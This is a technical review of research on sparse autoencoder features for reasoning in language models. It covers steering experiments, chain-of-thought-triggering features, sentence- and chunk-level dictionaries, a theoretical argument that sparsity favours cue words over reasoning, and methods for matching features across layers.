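The paper's 7-point accuracy gain was measured only on problems that a model had first answered incorrectly, so it isn't a gain in overall accuracy. The researchers added "wait" to the end of the model's reasoning so that it would continue, and steered the continuation toward a strategy chosen by a separately trained router. Compared with adding "wait" alone, steering raised the share of corrected answers by an average of 7 points across two models and three benchmarks. The largest increase was from 21% to 33%, for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH-500. A steering vector from labelled examples came within about 5 points of SAE-Steering on average. SAE-Steering might also turn some correct answers into wrong ones, which this experiment couldn't detect.

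### A learned choice of one feature per token

ReasonScore and SAE-Steering pick a feature in advance and amplify it throughout a passage. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) instead trains a small network, called a policy, to read the residual stream at one layer and choose one SAE feature to amplify at each token. During training, the policy receives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. To keep the policy from choosing the same few features repeatedly, the method starts each answer with a small set of allowed features and adds others as they become active. It produces a log of which feature the policy amplified at each token.

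On GSM8K, steering at layer 24 raised the accuracy of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B from 54.62% to 55.65%, averaged over three runs. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, accuracy rose from 52.06% to 55.37%, but most of that gain had little to do with knowledge or reasoning, because the unsteered model often gave a reply that was not one of the four options. Restricting the unsteered model to valid options raised its accuracy to 55.19%, and the steering policy reached 55.55% in the same comparison.

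Feature labels can also be unreliable. In the GSM8K logs, a feature labelled as responding to the word "vice" was involved in 11 corrected answers and 4 spoiled ones, while a feature labelled "understanding and problem-solving processes" was involved in 10 corrected and 17 spoiled. Someone searching the labels for reasoning features would have chosen the second feature, despite its worse results.

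To compare layers, Cho and colleagues trained separate policies at layers 10 and 20 and looked for points where the same partial solution led to a right or a wrong answer depending on the feature. They describe layer 10 features as concrete and tied to the wording of the text, and layer 20 features as more abstract. For example, the phrase "Initial Share" in a word problem triggered a "legal contracts" feature at layer 10, while a layer 20 feature for mathematical proofs responded to the structure of a derivation. In eight detailed cases, layer 10 gave the right answer in three, which involved counting and direct arithmetic, and layer 20 in five, which involved running totals, choices or variables. Eight cases are too few to establish that the layers handle different kinds of problem, and the descriptions of the layers rely on the same feature labels that failed to predict the features' effects.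 In one of the cases, an "emotional relationships" feature at layer 10 led to the right answer in a speed calculation.

The best layer also varied between tasks, from layer 5 for a test of social bias to layer 25 for a harder version of MMLU. The researchers also tried steering at several layers at once. This raised the score on HarmBench, the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, to 87.14%, from 49.12% with one layer. But they could not attribute a result to any one feature when features changed at several layers, so they kept the single-layer version as their main method. A variant that needed less compute, with one policy shared across the layers, reached 71.43% on HarmBench but scored slightly below the single-layer version on MMLU (55.00% against 55.55%). The researchers report no multi-layer result for GSM8K, so it is unclear whether steering several layers would help with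 multi-step word problems.

### A feature that starts step-by-step answers

The strongest results for a single layer come from models that were told not to reason. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave each of six models 1,000 GSM8K questions, once with an instruction to answer directly and once with an instruction to reason step by step. They compared feature activations under the two instructions at the first generated token, using one mid-to-late layer, and tested the features that differed most by steering with each. In the main experiments, they amplified the chosen feature only at the first generated token.

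The table shows accuracy on GSM8K in percent, with the average number of generated tokens in parentheses.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, steered | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 (17) | 73.3 (83) | 79.3 (234) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7 (12) | 88.8 (53) | 96.1 (268) |
| Qwen3 4B | 34.5 (32) | 60.0 (141) | 61.1 (421) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.2 (5) | 70.9 (101) | 92.7 (181) |

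He et al. interpret the feature as a signal for a latent reasoning mode that a step-by-step prompt normally switches on. Several observations fit this interpretation. The feature's activity peaks early in an answer and then falls quickly. Amplifying it usually adds little when the model already has a step-by-step prompt, and prompts that activate it more strongly don't produce more correct answers.

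The researchers also checked whether the feature depends on particular words. Prompts such as "Solve carefully" activated it too. A prompt to restate the problem using "First", "Next" and "Therefore", without any calculation, activated it less than the direct prompt did. This is evidence against the feature being a simple detector of step-by-step formatting. But the restatement prompt also included an instruction not to reason, so the feature may respond to whether the user has asked for reasoning.

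To test whether reasoning-related features are necessary, the researchers suppressed 25 of them at layer 29 of Qwen3 4B throughout the prompt and answer. With a step-by-step prompt, accuracy fell from 61.1% to 12.1% on GSM8K and from 98.8% to 62.8% on a set of logic puzzles. The answers stayed about as long as before, so the model could still write at length. This is good evidence that the features matter to the model's answers. It doesn't show that the switch by itself is necessary, because suppressing 25 features at every token is a much larger intervention than amplifying one feature at one token.

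The steered Llama 3.1 8B wrote 83 tokens on average instead of 17, which suggests how such a small intervention can have such a large effect. Once the model starts writing out steps, it can build on each written result without further steering. A single feature at one layer can start this process even if the arithmetic itself takes many layers.

### What a successful steering experiment establishes

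Steering can show that a feature influences a behaviour such as backtracking, but what the feature contributes is harder to determine. When steering makes a model write "let me check this another way", those words become new input, and the check itself takes place in later passes through all the layers. A feature that carries out part of a check can therefore produce the same text and the same gain in accuracy as a feature that only makes the model write that phrase. Ma and colleagues designed their tests, which add cue words to ordinary text, to address a related confusion between reasoning and its wording.

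Successful steering also doesn't show that the SAE has found a unit that the model uses, because cruder directions sometimes work as well. He and colleagues compared their features with the average difference between activations under the two instructions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.4% on GSM8K with this simpler vector and 73.3% with the SAE feature, while Gemma 3 4B scored 16.2% and 74.0%. Fang and colleagues also found that SAE features worked better, but Li and colleagues found no clear advantage. In *AxBench* (2025), a general benchmark for steering methods, even simple baselines outperform SAEs.

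Even features chosen at random can appear to help. In experiments by Cho and colleagues, amplifying random features raised the HarmBench score from 41.46% to 45.35%, about half the gain from the trained policy. The unsteered score had a standard deviation of nine points across runs, so both gains could be largely noise. A small improvement is weak evidence about a feature unless the researchers also report the effect of amplifying random features.

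To find out whether a model normally relies on a feature, researchers have to weaken it, as He and colleagues did. In a smaller test of this kind, Fang and colleagues subtracted the feature for a strategy, which made the strategy 30% less frequent and shortened the reasoning by 14%.

### Dictionaries for sentences, steps and longer passages

A single token may be too small a unit for reasoning. Backtracking, for example, relates what the model has just written to what it writes next, and may take a whole sentence to express. Some researchers have therefore trained SAEs on longer stretches of text.

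Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, divide a chain of thought into sentence-level steps at line breaks and represent each step by a single layer's activation at the token that ends it. They trained an SAE with 2,048 features on these activations, taken from the answers that R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, gave to 500 mathematics problems. The training used no labels. The researchers then had GPT-5 label steps as reflection, backtracking or other to see which features went with each. Reflection and backtracking features were generally easier to tell apart from other features in later layers than in early ones.

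The researchers averaged the features specific to reflection into one vector and weakened or strengthened it at the end of every step. On AIME 2025, the number of reflection steps ranged from 58.6 under the strongest suppression to 166.9 under the strongest amplification, compared with 90.5 without steering. They also searched for features that make the model's predictions more confident. Steering with these cut reflection steps from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9, while accuracy fell from 23.33% to 20.00%, a difference of one problem out of 30. An intervention can therefore remove most of the visible reflection without a comparable loss of correct answers, so the amount of such text is a poor measure of the reasoning behind it. The test is too small to show that reflection is useless to this model.

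Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, try to isolate what each reasoning step adds. Their encoder reads a step together with all the text before it and compresses them into a sparse code. A decoder then reconstructs the step from the code and the earlier text. Because the decoder already has the earlier text, the code only needs to contain what is new. When the researchers decoded a code in a different context, the output repeated almost nothing from the original context.

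Small classifiers given these codes predicted whether a GSM8K step was correct with 79% to 81% accuracy, compared with 74% using the step's combined token-level SAE features and 70% from always guessing the more common answer. On MATH-500, the token-level features gave slightly higher accuracy than the codes. Yang and colleagues conclude that language models have some information about whether a step is correct while they generate it, but their set-up doesn't establish this, because the encoder receives the finished step as input. The encoder is also a separate network, initialised from a small language model and then trained for this task, so its codes describe the content of the written step, not the activations of the model that generated it.

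Chunk-level SAEs stay closer to the original method. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, average the activations at layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. One version, Mean-Chunk, learns to reconstruct this average. Another, Cross-Chunk, uses it to predict the average of a neighbouring passage. This favours information the two passages share over their exact wording. In a random sample, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk features tracked a concept or function that no surface rule could explain, compared with 17.2% for an ordinary token-level SAE.

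These SAEs still use activations from only one layer, and averaging discards the order of events within a passage. They can show that a passage contains backtracking, but not at which token the model backtracked or how earlier layers led to it.

Wang and colleagues also rewrote passages to remove words such as "wait" while keeping the backtracking. The Mean-Chunk feature for backtracking still detected 66% of them, while the corresponding features from two token-level SAEs detected less than 5%. On the original reasoning passages, which contained the cue words, one of those token-level SAEs had the highest detection rate.

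## Why a single-layer feature may track wording instead of reasoning

A feature that only detects a stock phrase such as "wait" or "first, I need to" can look like a reasoning feature when researchers compare chains of thought with other text. Ma and colleagues (ICML 2026) give a mathematical reason why SAEs might favour such phrases, and test what candidate features respond to.

### Why sparsity favours a stable cue

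Their argument uses a simplified picture of the activations on reasoning text. Each activation has one part that is always the same, the cue, and another that changes from one piece of reasoning to the next, along with the phrasing and the choice of steps:

h = a v₁ + b g

Here v₁ is the direction of the cue and a is its strength. The random vector g is spread evenly over k − 1 other directions, v₂ to vₖ, all at right angles to v₁ and to each other. Its squared length averages 1, so the varied part has an average energy (squared length) of b².

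The model gives the SAE an ideal dictionary, with exactly one feature for each of the k directions. Without a penalty, this SAE would rebuild h perfectly, so any loss must come from the pressure toward sparsity. With an L1 penalty, the problem splits into k separate ones because the directions are at right angles. If x is the component of h along one direction, the best value z for that feature minimises

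(x − z)² + λ|z|

The solution moves x toward zero by λ/2, which is the shrinkage described earlier, or sets it to exactly zero if its absolute value is λ/2 or less.

At λ = 0.5, a cue of strength 1 shrinks to 0.75. If b = 1, the varied part has as much energy as the cue, but it divides that energy among k − 1 components with a typical size of b/√(k − 1). With 64 directions, the typical size is 0.125, only half the threshold of 0.25, so most components become zero. The ratio of the threshold to the typical size is

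u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b)

and Ma and colleagues prove that the energy the SAE keeps from the varied part is, on average, at most

b² · √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2)/u

The table shows what this allows for λ = 0.5 and b = 1. The last column uses an exact formula from their proof, which gives lower values than the simpler bound.

| Directions in the varied part | Typical size of a component | u | Most energy the bound allows | Exact average |
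|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 64 | 0.125 | 2 | 5% | 1.2% |
| 144 | 0.083 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.04% |

In all three cases, the reconstruction retains 56% of the cue's energy (0.75²). The error term contains the rest of the activation, including nearly all of a high-dimensional, varied part.

Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK SAEs, but it is weaker in practice. If K features may be active and there are k directions, the features capture at most a fraction K/(k − 1) × (2 ln(2(k − 1)) + 2) of the varied part's energy. With 50 active features, this bound is 46% for 2,000 directions, but it exceeds 100% for 144 directions and so sets no limit.

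The proof applies to anything that stays the same across examples, whether or not v₁ is a word. If a model had a stable direction for backtracking itself, the theorem would predict that an SAE keeps it. The conclusion about wording therefore depends on the assumption that wording is stable and reasoning varies. The proof also assumes that the variation is spread evenly in all directions, which leaves no pattern for an SAE to learn. Real reasoning may contain recurring patterns that warrant their own features. Ma and colleagues present the theory as motivation for their experiments, not as a description of how SAEs train.

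### What counts as a reasoning feature

For their experiments, Ma and colleagues set three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. It must be much more active on text that involves reasoning than on other text. It must not become active just because ordinary text contains phrases common in reasoning. And it must stay active when the wording of the reasoning changes.

To find candidates that meet the first criterion, the researchers took 1,000 texts from each of three collections: chains of thought for hard mathematics problems, chains of thought for general questions, and ordinary text from books, articles and websites. They cut each text to at most 64 tokens and recorded every feature's highest activation in that text. They ranked the features by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and usually kept the top 100.

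They repeated this in 22 configurations. The 14 main ones pair each of the two reasoning collections with three layers of Gemma 3 12B, three layers of Gemma 3 4B, and layer 19 of R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Another six use older models, and two use different ranking methods.

This way of choosing candidates favours features that detect single words. A feature that spikes on one token gets a higher maximum than one that is moderately active throughout a passage. Sixty-four tokens, roughly 50 words, are also too few for much backtracking or for checking a result against earlier work. In the main configurations, between 30% and 78% of the candidates got more than half of their total activation from 30 different tokens.

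### Adding cue words to ordinary text

To test the second criterion, the researchers found the tokens that activated each candidate feature most and inserted a few of them into ordinary texts. They tried eight ways of inserting them, such as putting three tokens at the start or scattering pairs of tokens through the text, and classified each feature by the largest effect.

Of the 1,400 candidates in the main configurations, 44% showed a large increase in activation (d of at least 0.8), 12% a medium one and 18% a small one (d between 0.2 and 0.5). The remaining 26% hardly changed. The share with at least a small increase ranged from 45% to 90% across the main configurations. The paper's abstract gives this range for all 22 configurations, but the range for all 22 is 43% to 96%. The lowest figures come from the two Gemma 2 models, where the average effect was also small.

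These results show that cue words alone can raise a feature's activation, but they don't show that cue words account for all of it. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, the inserted tokens raised the candidate features' mean activation on ordinary text from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on mathematical reasoning text. The median rose only from 26 to 69, less than half of the 144 on reasoning text. Some features may therefore respond both to a cue and to something else in the reasoning, which Ma and colleagues do not rule out.

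A cue can also be part of the reasoning. *Oops, Wait* (2026) reports that "wait" and "alternatively" are more common in attempts that lead to a wrong answer, and suggests that models use these words to revise faulty reasoning. A feature that helps produce "wait" might therefore carry information about whether the model has detected a problem, even if the feature also activates on "wait" in a recipe.

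### Counterexamples written by a language model

The main configurations left 364 candidates that hardly responded to inserted tokens. Ma and colleagues tested up to 20 from each configuration, 248 in total, against the third criterion and again against the second. They gave Gemini 3 Pro the tokens and passages that activated a feature most and asked it to guess what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

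- Ordinary text that contains the suspected pattern. This counted as a false positive if the feature's activation exceeded half its maximum on the reasoning examples.
- Paraphrases of reasoning that had strongly activated the feature. These counted as false negatives if its activation stayed below 5% of that maximum.

The search ended when it had found three of each kind, or after ten rounds. Gemini then judged each feature on all the evidence. It classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning feature, with high confidence in 236 cases. It examined 126 more features in the other eight configurations and again found none.

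One feature in Gemma 3 4B detected the word "I" in the phrase "First, I need to". It was just as active when the sentence went on to describe unlocking a front door. When Gemini rewrote the solution to a marble problem without that phrase, the feature did not activate, although the arithmetic was the same.

Some of the other published counterexamples are less convincing. A supposedly non-reasoning text about assembling a bookshelf includes the words "I first need to determine which board is the bottom piece" and then describes looking for pre-drilled holes. This is simple practical planning, so a planning feature should activate on it. In another case, the original passage planned an answer about the ethics of AI, while the paraphrase only states that ethical risks are greatest during data collection. A reasoning feature should not activate on the paraphrase, because it keeps the topic but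 drops the reasoning.

The test is also very strict. Gemini had up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample, so a feature that failed on only 6% of them would produce three failures on average. But of the 153 features for which the paper gives the number of rounds, 75% had three failures of each kind within two rounds, or at most ten attempts, so many of them are clearly easy to fool. It is less clear whether any feature could have passed, because the researchers did not try the procedure on one already known to meet the criteria.

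The results also apply only to features chosen by comparing activations on two kinds of text. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Ma and colleagues used the SAE from Galichin and colleagues but selected their own candidates, so they did not specifically test the 46 features found with ReasonScore. They also did not test features selected by their effects on the model's output.

### The steering experiment

In a smaller experiment, Ma and colleagues steered Gemma 3 12B with each of the three top-ranked features from layer 22. They added the feature's direction at twice its highest activation on reasoning text. The table shows the resulting accuracy in percent.

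| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 37.9 |
| 1053 | 20.0 | 13.6 |
| 0 | 10.0 | 20.2 |
| 578 | 26.7 | 33.3 |

Steering feature 578 had little effect on benchmark performance, but steering either of the other two features cut the GPQA score by almost half or more. The abstract describes the changes in performance as minimal, and Ma and colleagues make the same claim in a summary for general readers. Random guessing would score about 25% on GPQA, whose questions have four options, so scores below that suggest that the steered model often failed to give a usable answer.

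These drops do not support the claim that the features carry out reasoning or the claim that they hardly matter. Steering a model strongly enough in almost any direction can disrupt it, and the paper reports no comparison with equally strong steering in random directions. Galichin and colleagues reported gains from steering, but they used a different model and different features, so the two results do not contradict each other.

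### When one concept has several features

A feature that doesn't activate on a paraphrase may still represent part of a reasoning concept, because SAEs often divide one concept among several features. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways this happens.

In feature splitting, an SAE learns several narrower features instead of one general feature. For example, an SAE for Gemma 2 2B had one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". Anyone who finds both can easily combine them.

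Feature absorption is harder to notice. It occurs when one concept always comes with another, as in the word "short", which always starts with S. An SAE could represent this word with two features, "short" and "starts with S", or it could include both directions in the "short" feature and leave the other feature off. Suppose the two directions are at right angles and each has strength 1. Using two features then gives an L1 penalty of 2λ. A single feature along the diagonal needs a strength of √2, which gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of only about 1.4λ.

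Chanin and colleagues first demonstrated absorption with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, the SAE's feature for the more general one stopped responding whenever both were present. In layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, they then found a feature that seemed to detect tokens starting with S but did not respond to "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. Ablating the "short" feature made the model worse at naming the first letter, but not when they first removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser ones.

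The same could happen with reasoning. Many of Gemini's paraphrases replace first-person planning with impersonal sentences. An SAE might have one feature for "I need to subtract" and another for "the problem requires subtraction". Each would fail the third criterion, although the two together might pass. Ma and colleagues tested each feature on its own, so their results do not show whether a different feature became active on the paraphrases.

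Unlike the effect in Ma and colleagues' theorem, absorption requires one concept to be a special case of another, and it moves a direction from the general feature to the specific one. In the theorem, the SAE drops the varied part because each of its components is too small to justify the penalty. After absorption, the missing information is still in the SAE's code, and a classifier that reads all the features may recover it. If the penalty has suppressed the information, it is in the error term, so the classifier would need the original activations.

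The type of SAE can also affect the result. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares two families of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, using 474 pairs of features matched by token. The number of layers with a causally necessary feature differed by at most two between the families 93% of the time for tokens from code and mathematics, but only 29% of the time for function words. Some reasoning cues, such as "but" and "so", are function words, so conclusions about their features may depend on which SAE a researcher uses.

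### Other explanations for a failed search

Ma and colleagues examined each layer separately and did not compare single-layer features with features that span layers. Their results therefore do not show that reasoning is spread over several layers, even if no single feature tracks it. The relevant information could be at one layer, in a form that no single SAE feature captures.

Information about reasoning may be spread across many features. Suppose 100 independent features are each slightly more active during reasoning, by 0.2 standard deviations. None would qualify as a candidate reasoning feature, because Ma and colleagues required a difference of at least 0.3. But the sum of their activations would differ by 2 standard deviations (0.2 × √100), enough to rank a reasoning passage above an ordinary one about 92% of the time.

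Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) give evidence in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* that a whole layer contains more than its individual features reveal. They trained linear classifiers on the activations of single layers to distinguish eight reasoning operations, such as recalling a formula, deduction and arithmetic. GPT-5 labelled the passages, and its labels matched the human majority for 76% of a sample. The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random passage with the operation above a random one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5.

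For Qwen3-8B, the activation-based classifiers reached an average AUROC of 0.937. Classifiers that used only the words in the passage reached 0.849, and those that used only its position in the chain of thought reached 0.718. On passages selected for having words typical of a different operation, the activation-based classifiers still scored 0.919. Wording therefore explains much of the difference between operations, but probably not all of it. The comparison may overstate how much the layer adds, because the word-based classifiers used neither word order nor the preceding text, which also influences the activations.

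Jeong and colleagues did not train SAEs, so it is unclear whether an SAE would divide this information among many features or lose it in the error term. Their classifiers show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. The classifiers worked best in the middle layers, whereas *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) finds that reasoning-related SAE features become much easier to separate in the last part of the network, where the most prominent words are connectives such as "if", "then" and "so". This difference would make sense if SAE features depend more on wording than whole-layer classifiers do, but neither paper tests that directly.

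The information could also be encoded nonlinearly, so that no single direction captures it. Suppose one feature is active when a model's result is even and another when the problem requires an even answer. The model has made a mistake if exactly one of them is active. If all four combinations are equally common, each feature is active in half of the mistakes and half of the correct cases, so comparing average activations would identify neither feature. An SAE feature depends on a single direction and a threshold, so it cannot be active for both kinds of mistake and inactive for both kinds of correct result. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning may be represented nonlinearly, but they did not test for it.

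A third possibility is that the information is spread over tokens. Jeong and colleagues found that the signal for an operation was often concentrated on a few tokens in early layers but spread across the passage in middle and late ones. Wang and colleagues provide more direct evidence with their chunk-level SAEs. Mean-Chunk was far better than the token-level SAEs at detecting backtracking without cue words, and it used the same layer, so averaging over a passage improved detection without information from other layers.

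The comparison favours the chunk-level SAEs because the researchers chose which words to remove or keep based only on the token-level features. They removed the words that had activated those features to make the passages without cues, then kept the same words in a second set of passages, which contained cues but no reasoning.

Wang and colleagues also computed a combined score for five kinds of reasoning, including planning and induction. It averages the share of cue-free reasoning passages that a feature detects and the share of cue-only passages that it ignores. A feature that never responds would score 50%. The standard token-level SAE scored 46.6%, and one chunk-level design scored between 59.2% and 64.0% in three of its settings. Chunk-level features do better, but they are still far from reliable detectors of reasoning.

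Some reasoning may still depend on several layers in ways that no single-layer method captures. To support this explanation, researchers would have to compare methods that span layers with the best single-layer ones, including whole-layer classifiers and chunk-level SAEs, on the same controlled texts. A dictionary that covers several layers could also have the problem that Ma and colleagues describe, because its training still rewards sparsity and a cue such as "wait" may leave a stable trace in many layers.

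## Connecting the features of separately trained layers

Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind, covers every layer of Gemma 2. With such a collection, researchers can study several layers without training anything new, if they can match the features at one layer to those at the next. Most matching methods compare the features' directions, so they work best for features that a layer leaves unchanged.

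### Persistence and change in a small example

Suppose a model is completing the sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Before layer 21, the residual stream contains features for "Texas", "say a capital" and "cattle". Layer 21 removes "cattle", and its MLP reads the other two features and writes "Austin" in a new direction. Two SAEs, one on each side of the layer, learn three features each. The table shows made-up cosine similarities between the features' directions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

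| Before layer 21 | Texas, after | Say a capital, after | Austin, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Say a capital | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Cattle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Linking the most similar features across layers correctly shows that "Texas" and "say a capital" persisted. But the "Austin" feature in layer 21 resembles no earlier feature, even though the layer computed it from those two. If every feature must have a partner, "Austin" is wrongly linked to "cattle", the only feature left.

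In a real model, the "Texas" and "Austin" features might have somewhat similar directions because the concepts are related. This similarity wouldn't be evidence of a reasoning step either, since it would be the same whether or not the model used Texas to find Austin.

### Matching features one to one

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, assume that neighbouring layers have largely the same features in a different order. Their method, SAE Match, looks for the order that makes the two dictionaries most alike. If dᵢ is the direction that feature i writes at one layer, and d′ is the direction of its partner at the next, the method chooses partners to minimise

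the sum, over all features i, of ‖dᵢ − d′‖²

No two features may share a partner. The researchers usually included the encoder weights in the comparison, but the decoder weights alone worked about as well. The method uses only the SAEs' weights, so it needs no text.

The residual stream grows in magnitude from layer to layer, and so do the thresholds of Gemma Scope's JumpReLU features. The researchers therefore "fold" each threshold into the weights, multiplying the feature's writing direction by the threshold and dividing its activation by the same number. For example, a feature with a threshold of 4 and an activation of 8 becomes one with a threshold of 1 and an activation of 2, and its direction becomes four times as long. Folding leaves the SAE's output unchanged, but it improved the matches by taking each feature's typical strength into account.

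To check the matches in Gemma 2 2B, the researchers had a language model compare text descriptions of the paired features. Almost no pairs had the same meaning in the early layers, but the number of pairs that did rose after layer 10. The choice of SAEs may partly explain the poor early results. The average number of active features ranged from 59 to 141 across the first five layers, and SAEs with more similar averages gave better results. In the later layers, matched features remained noticeably similar for about five layers.

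Balagansky and colleagues also used the matches to skip a layer. They encoded the state before the layer, reordered the feature activations according to the matches, and decoded them with the next layer's SAE. From layer 10 onward, this hardly affected the model's predictions. But keeping the previous layer's reconstruction worked as well in later layers and better in early ones. The test therefore shows that a single late layer changes little on average text, though it could still make a few important changes on prompts that require reasoning.

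### Flow graphs

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, drop the one-to-one rule and also look inside each layer. For a feature in the residual stream after a layer, they find the most similar writing direction in three other dictionaries, trained on the stream before the layer, the attention output and the MLP output. The similarities suggest where the feature came from:

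- If it resembles only a feature in the earlier stream, the layer probably carried it over.
- If it also resembles a feature in a block's output, the block probably modified it.
- If it resembles only a feature in a block's output, the block may have created it.
- If it resembles none of them, the method cannot explain it.

In the example above, "Austin" would resemble a feature of the MLP output but no feature in the earlier residual stream, so the method would correctly identify it as new. The method would not show that the MLP had used "Texas" as an input, because the comparison does not use the MLP's weights.

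Repeating the comparison layer by layer produces a flow graph, which traces a feature's likely history through the model. One graph for Gemma 2 2B leads to a particle physics feature at layer 24. At layer 7, the feature on this path has a similarity of 0.82 to an MLP feature for datasets and measurements, but only 0.3 to its closest match in the earlier residual stream, a feature for dark matter. At layer 17, the feature on the path has a similarity of 0.79 to an MLP feature for gauge theories, and later features on the path have more theoretical descriptions. Laptev and colleagues suggest that the MLPs added meaning at these two layers. The graph shows a topic changing with depth, but it doesn't show the model deriving a conclusion from earlier features.

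The researchers tested the links in two ways. First, they checked whether a feature's matches were active on the same token as the feature itself, using samples of web text, stories, mathematics and code. The most common result was that none were. Second, they removed matched features at layers 6, 12 and 18 and recorded whether the later feature switched off. Removing the most similar feature in each dictionary worked better than removing one chosen at random from the five most similar, so similarity gives some information about causal influence. When a feature had matches in both the stream and a block, switching it off usually required removing all of them.

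Flow graphs can also be used to find features to steer at several layers at once. Laptev and colleagues tried to keep scientific concepts out of continuations of a sentence about the biggest problem in theoretical physics. They began with ten features and used flow graphs to find related ones at other layers. Weakening the related features at all layers up to a chosen one worked better than weakening only the original ten, and the result depended less on the exact steering strength. When they tried to introduce a topic instead, steering several layers made it more prominent but often made the text less coherent.

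A flow graph may explain one strange steering result. Other researchers had found that strongly amplifying a "London" feature at layer 12 made the model write about fashion shows and exhibitions. The flow graph for this feature contains fashion features in earlier layers, so the London feature may have inherited some of their meaning. Laptev and colleagues did not test this by removing the fashion features.

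### One dictionary for many layers

Training one SAE on all layers makes matching unnecessary, since each feature has the same index and direction at every layer. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, did this mainly with Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They treated the residual stream after each layer as a separate training example. The method assumes that a direction has the same meaning at every layer.

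Over 10 million tokens, most features were active at several layers, but on any single token a feature was usually active at only one. The researchers had expected a feature to switch on at one layer and stay on in later ones. If a feature is active only at layer 2 on half of its tokens and only at layer 6 on the other half, the variance of its layer number is 4 across all tokens but 0 within each token. In the Pythia models, the average variance within a single token was only about 1% to 10% of a feature's variance across all tokens.

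Changes in how the model represents the same information from layer to layer might explain this. To correct for them, Lawson and colleagues used the tuned lens, a learned transformation that brings each layer's state closer to the form used in the last layer. Features were then active at somewhat more layers on a single token, but the overall pattern stayed the same. The TopK rule might also contribute, because it keeps only 32 features per state. A feature can drop out of the code when stronger ones appear, even if its direction is still in the residual stream.

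A multi-layer SAE can show at which layers a feature is active, but it encodes each layer's state separately and does not combine evidence from several layers into one feature. Lawson and colleagues first tried joining the states of all layers into one vector, an approach better suited to cross-layer superposition. They abandoned it because a single code for all layers can't show at which layer a feature appears or disappears.

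Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, also use one shared dictionary, but their RouteSAE encodes only one layer for each input. If x₁ to x_L are the residual stream vectors at the available layers, a small network called a router computes

p = softmax(W(x₁ + x₂ + … + x_L))

The matrix W is learned, and p contains one probability per layer. The router selects the layer with the highest probability, and the SAE encodes that layer's vector multiplied by the probability. This multiplication lets the router learn from the reconstruction error. The method assumes that different features are strongest at different depths, and that one well-chosen layer is enough for each input.

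Shi and colleagues trained RouteSAE on the middle half of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct's layers. With 64 active features, it found 22.5% more interpretable features than the baseline SAEs, and its interpretability score was 22.3% higher. But choosing layers at random sometimes produced even more interpretable features, so access to several layers may explain much of the increase in the number of features. However, replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction changed the model's output more when layers were chosen at random than when the trained router chose them.

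RouteSAE can't show a multi-step computation at a single token, because it encodes only one layer for each token. The router also learns to choose layers that the SAE can reconstruct well, and a result may first appear in a different layer.

### Different seeds, different features

Matching separately trained dictionaries works only if both SAEs learn the features that persist between layers. But SAEs can learn different features even from the same layer. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed used to set their initial weights, then matched their features one to one. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both matched to the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42% of their 32,768 features for an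 MLP in Pythia 160M, and 30% of about 131,000 features for an MLP in Llama 3 8B.

Earlier results were more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that its training runs were robust to changing the seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier studies of GPT-2 used smaller dictionaries and ReLU SAEs. Their own ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty also agreed with each other more than their TopK SAEs did. Many features that appeared with only one seed had clear meanings, so a plausible description doesn't show that another SAE would find the same feature.

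This raises a doubt about SAE Match. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same seed, and they think the positive results probably depend on this. With a shared seed, feature 500 at layer 10 and feature 500 at layer 11 start with the same direction and might stay similar. But Balagansky and colleagues found that features with the same number did not match well, which suggests that the shared seed is not the whole explanation. Repeating the matching with SAEs trained from different seeds would show how much the shared seed matters.

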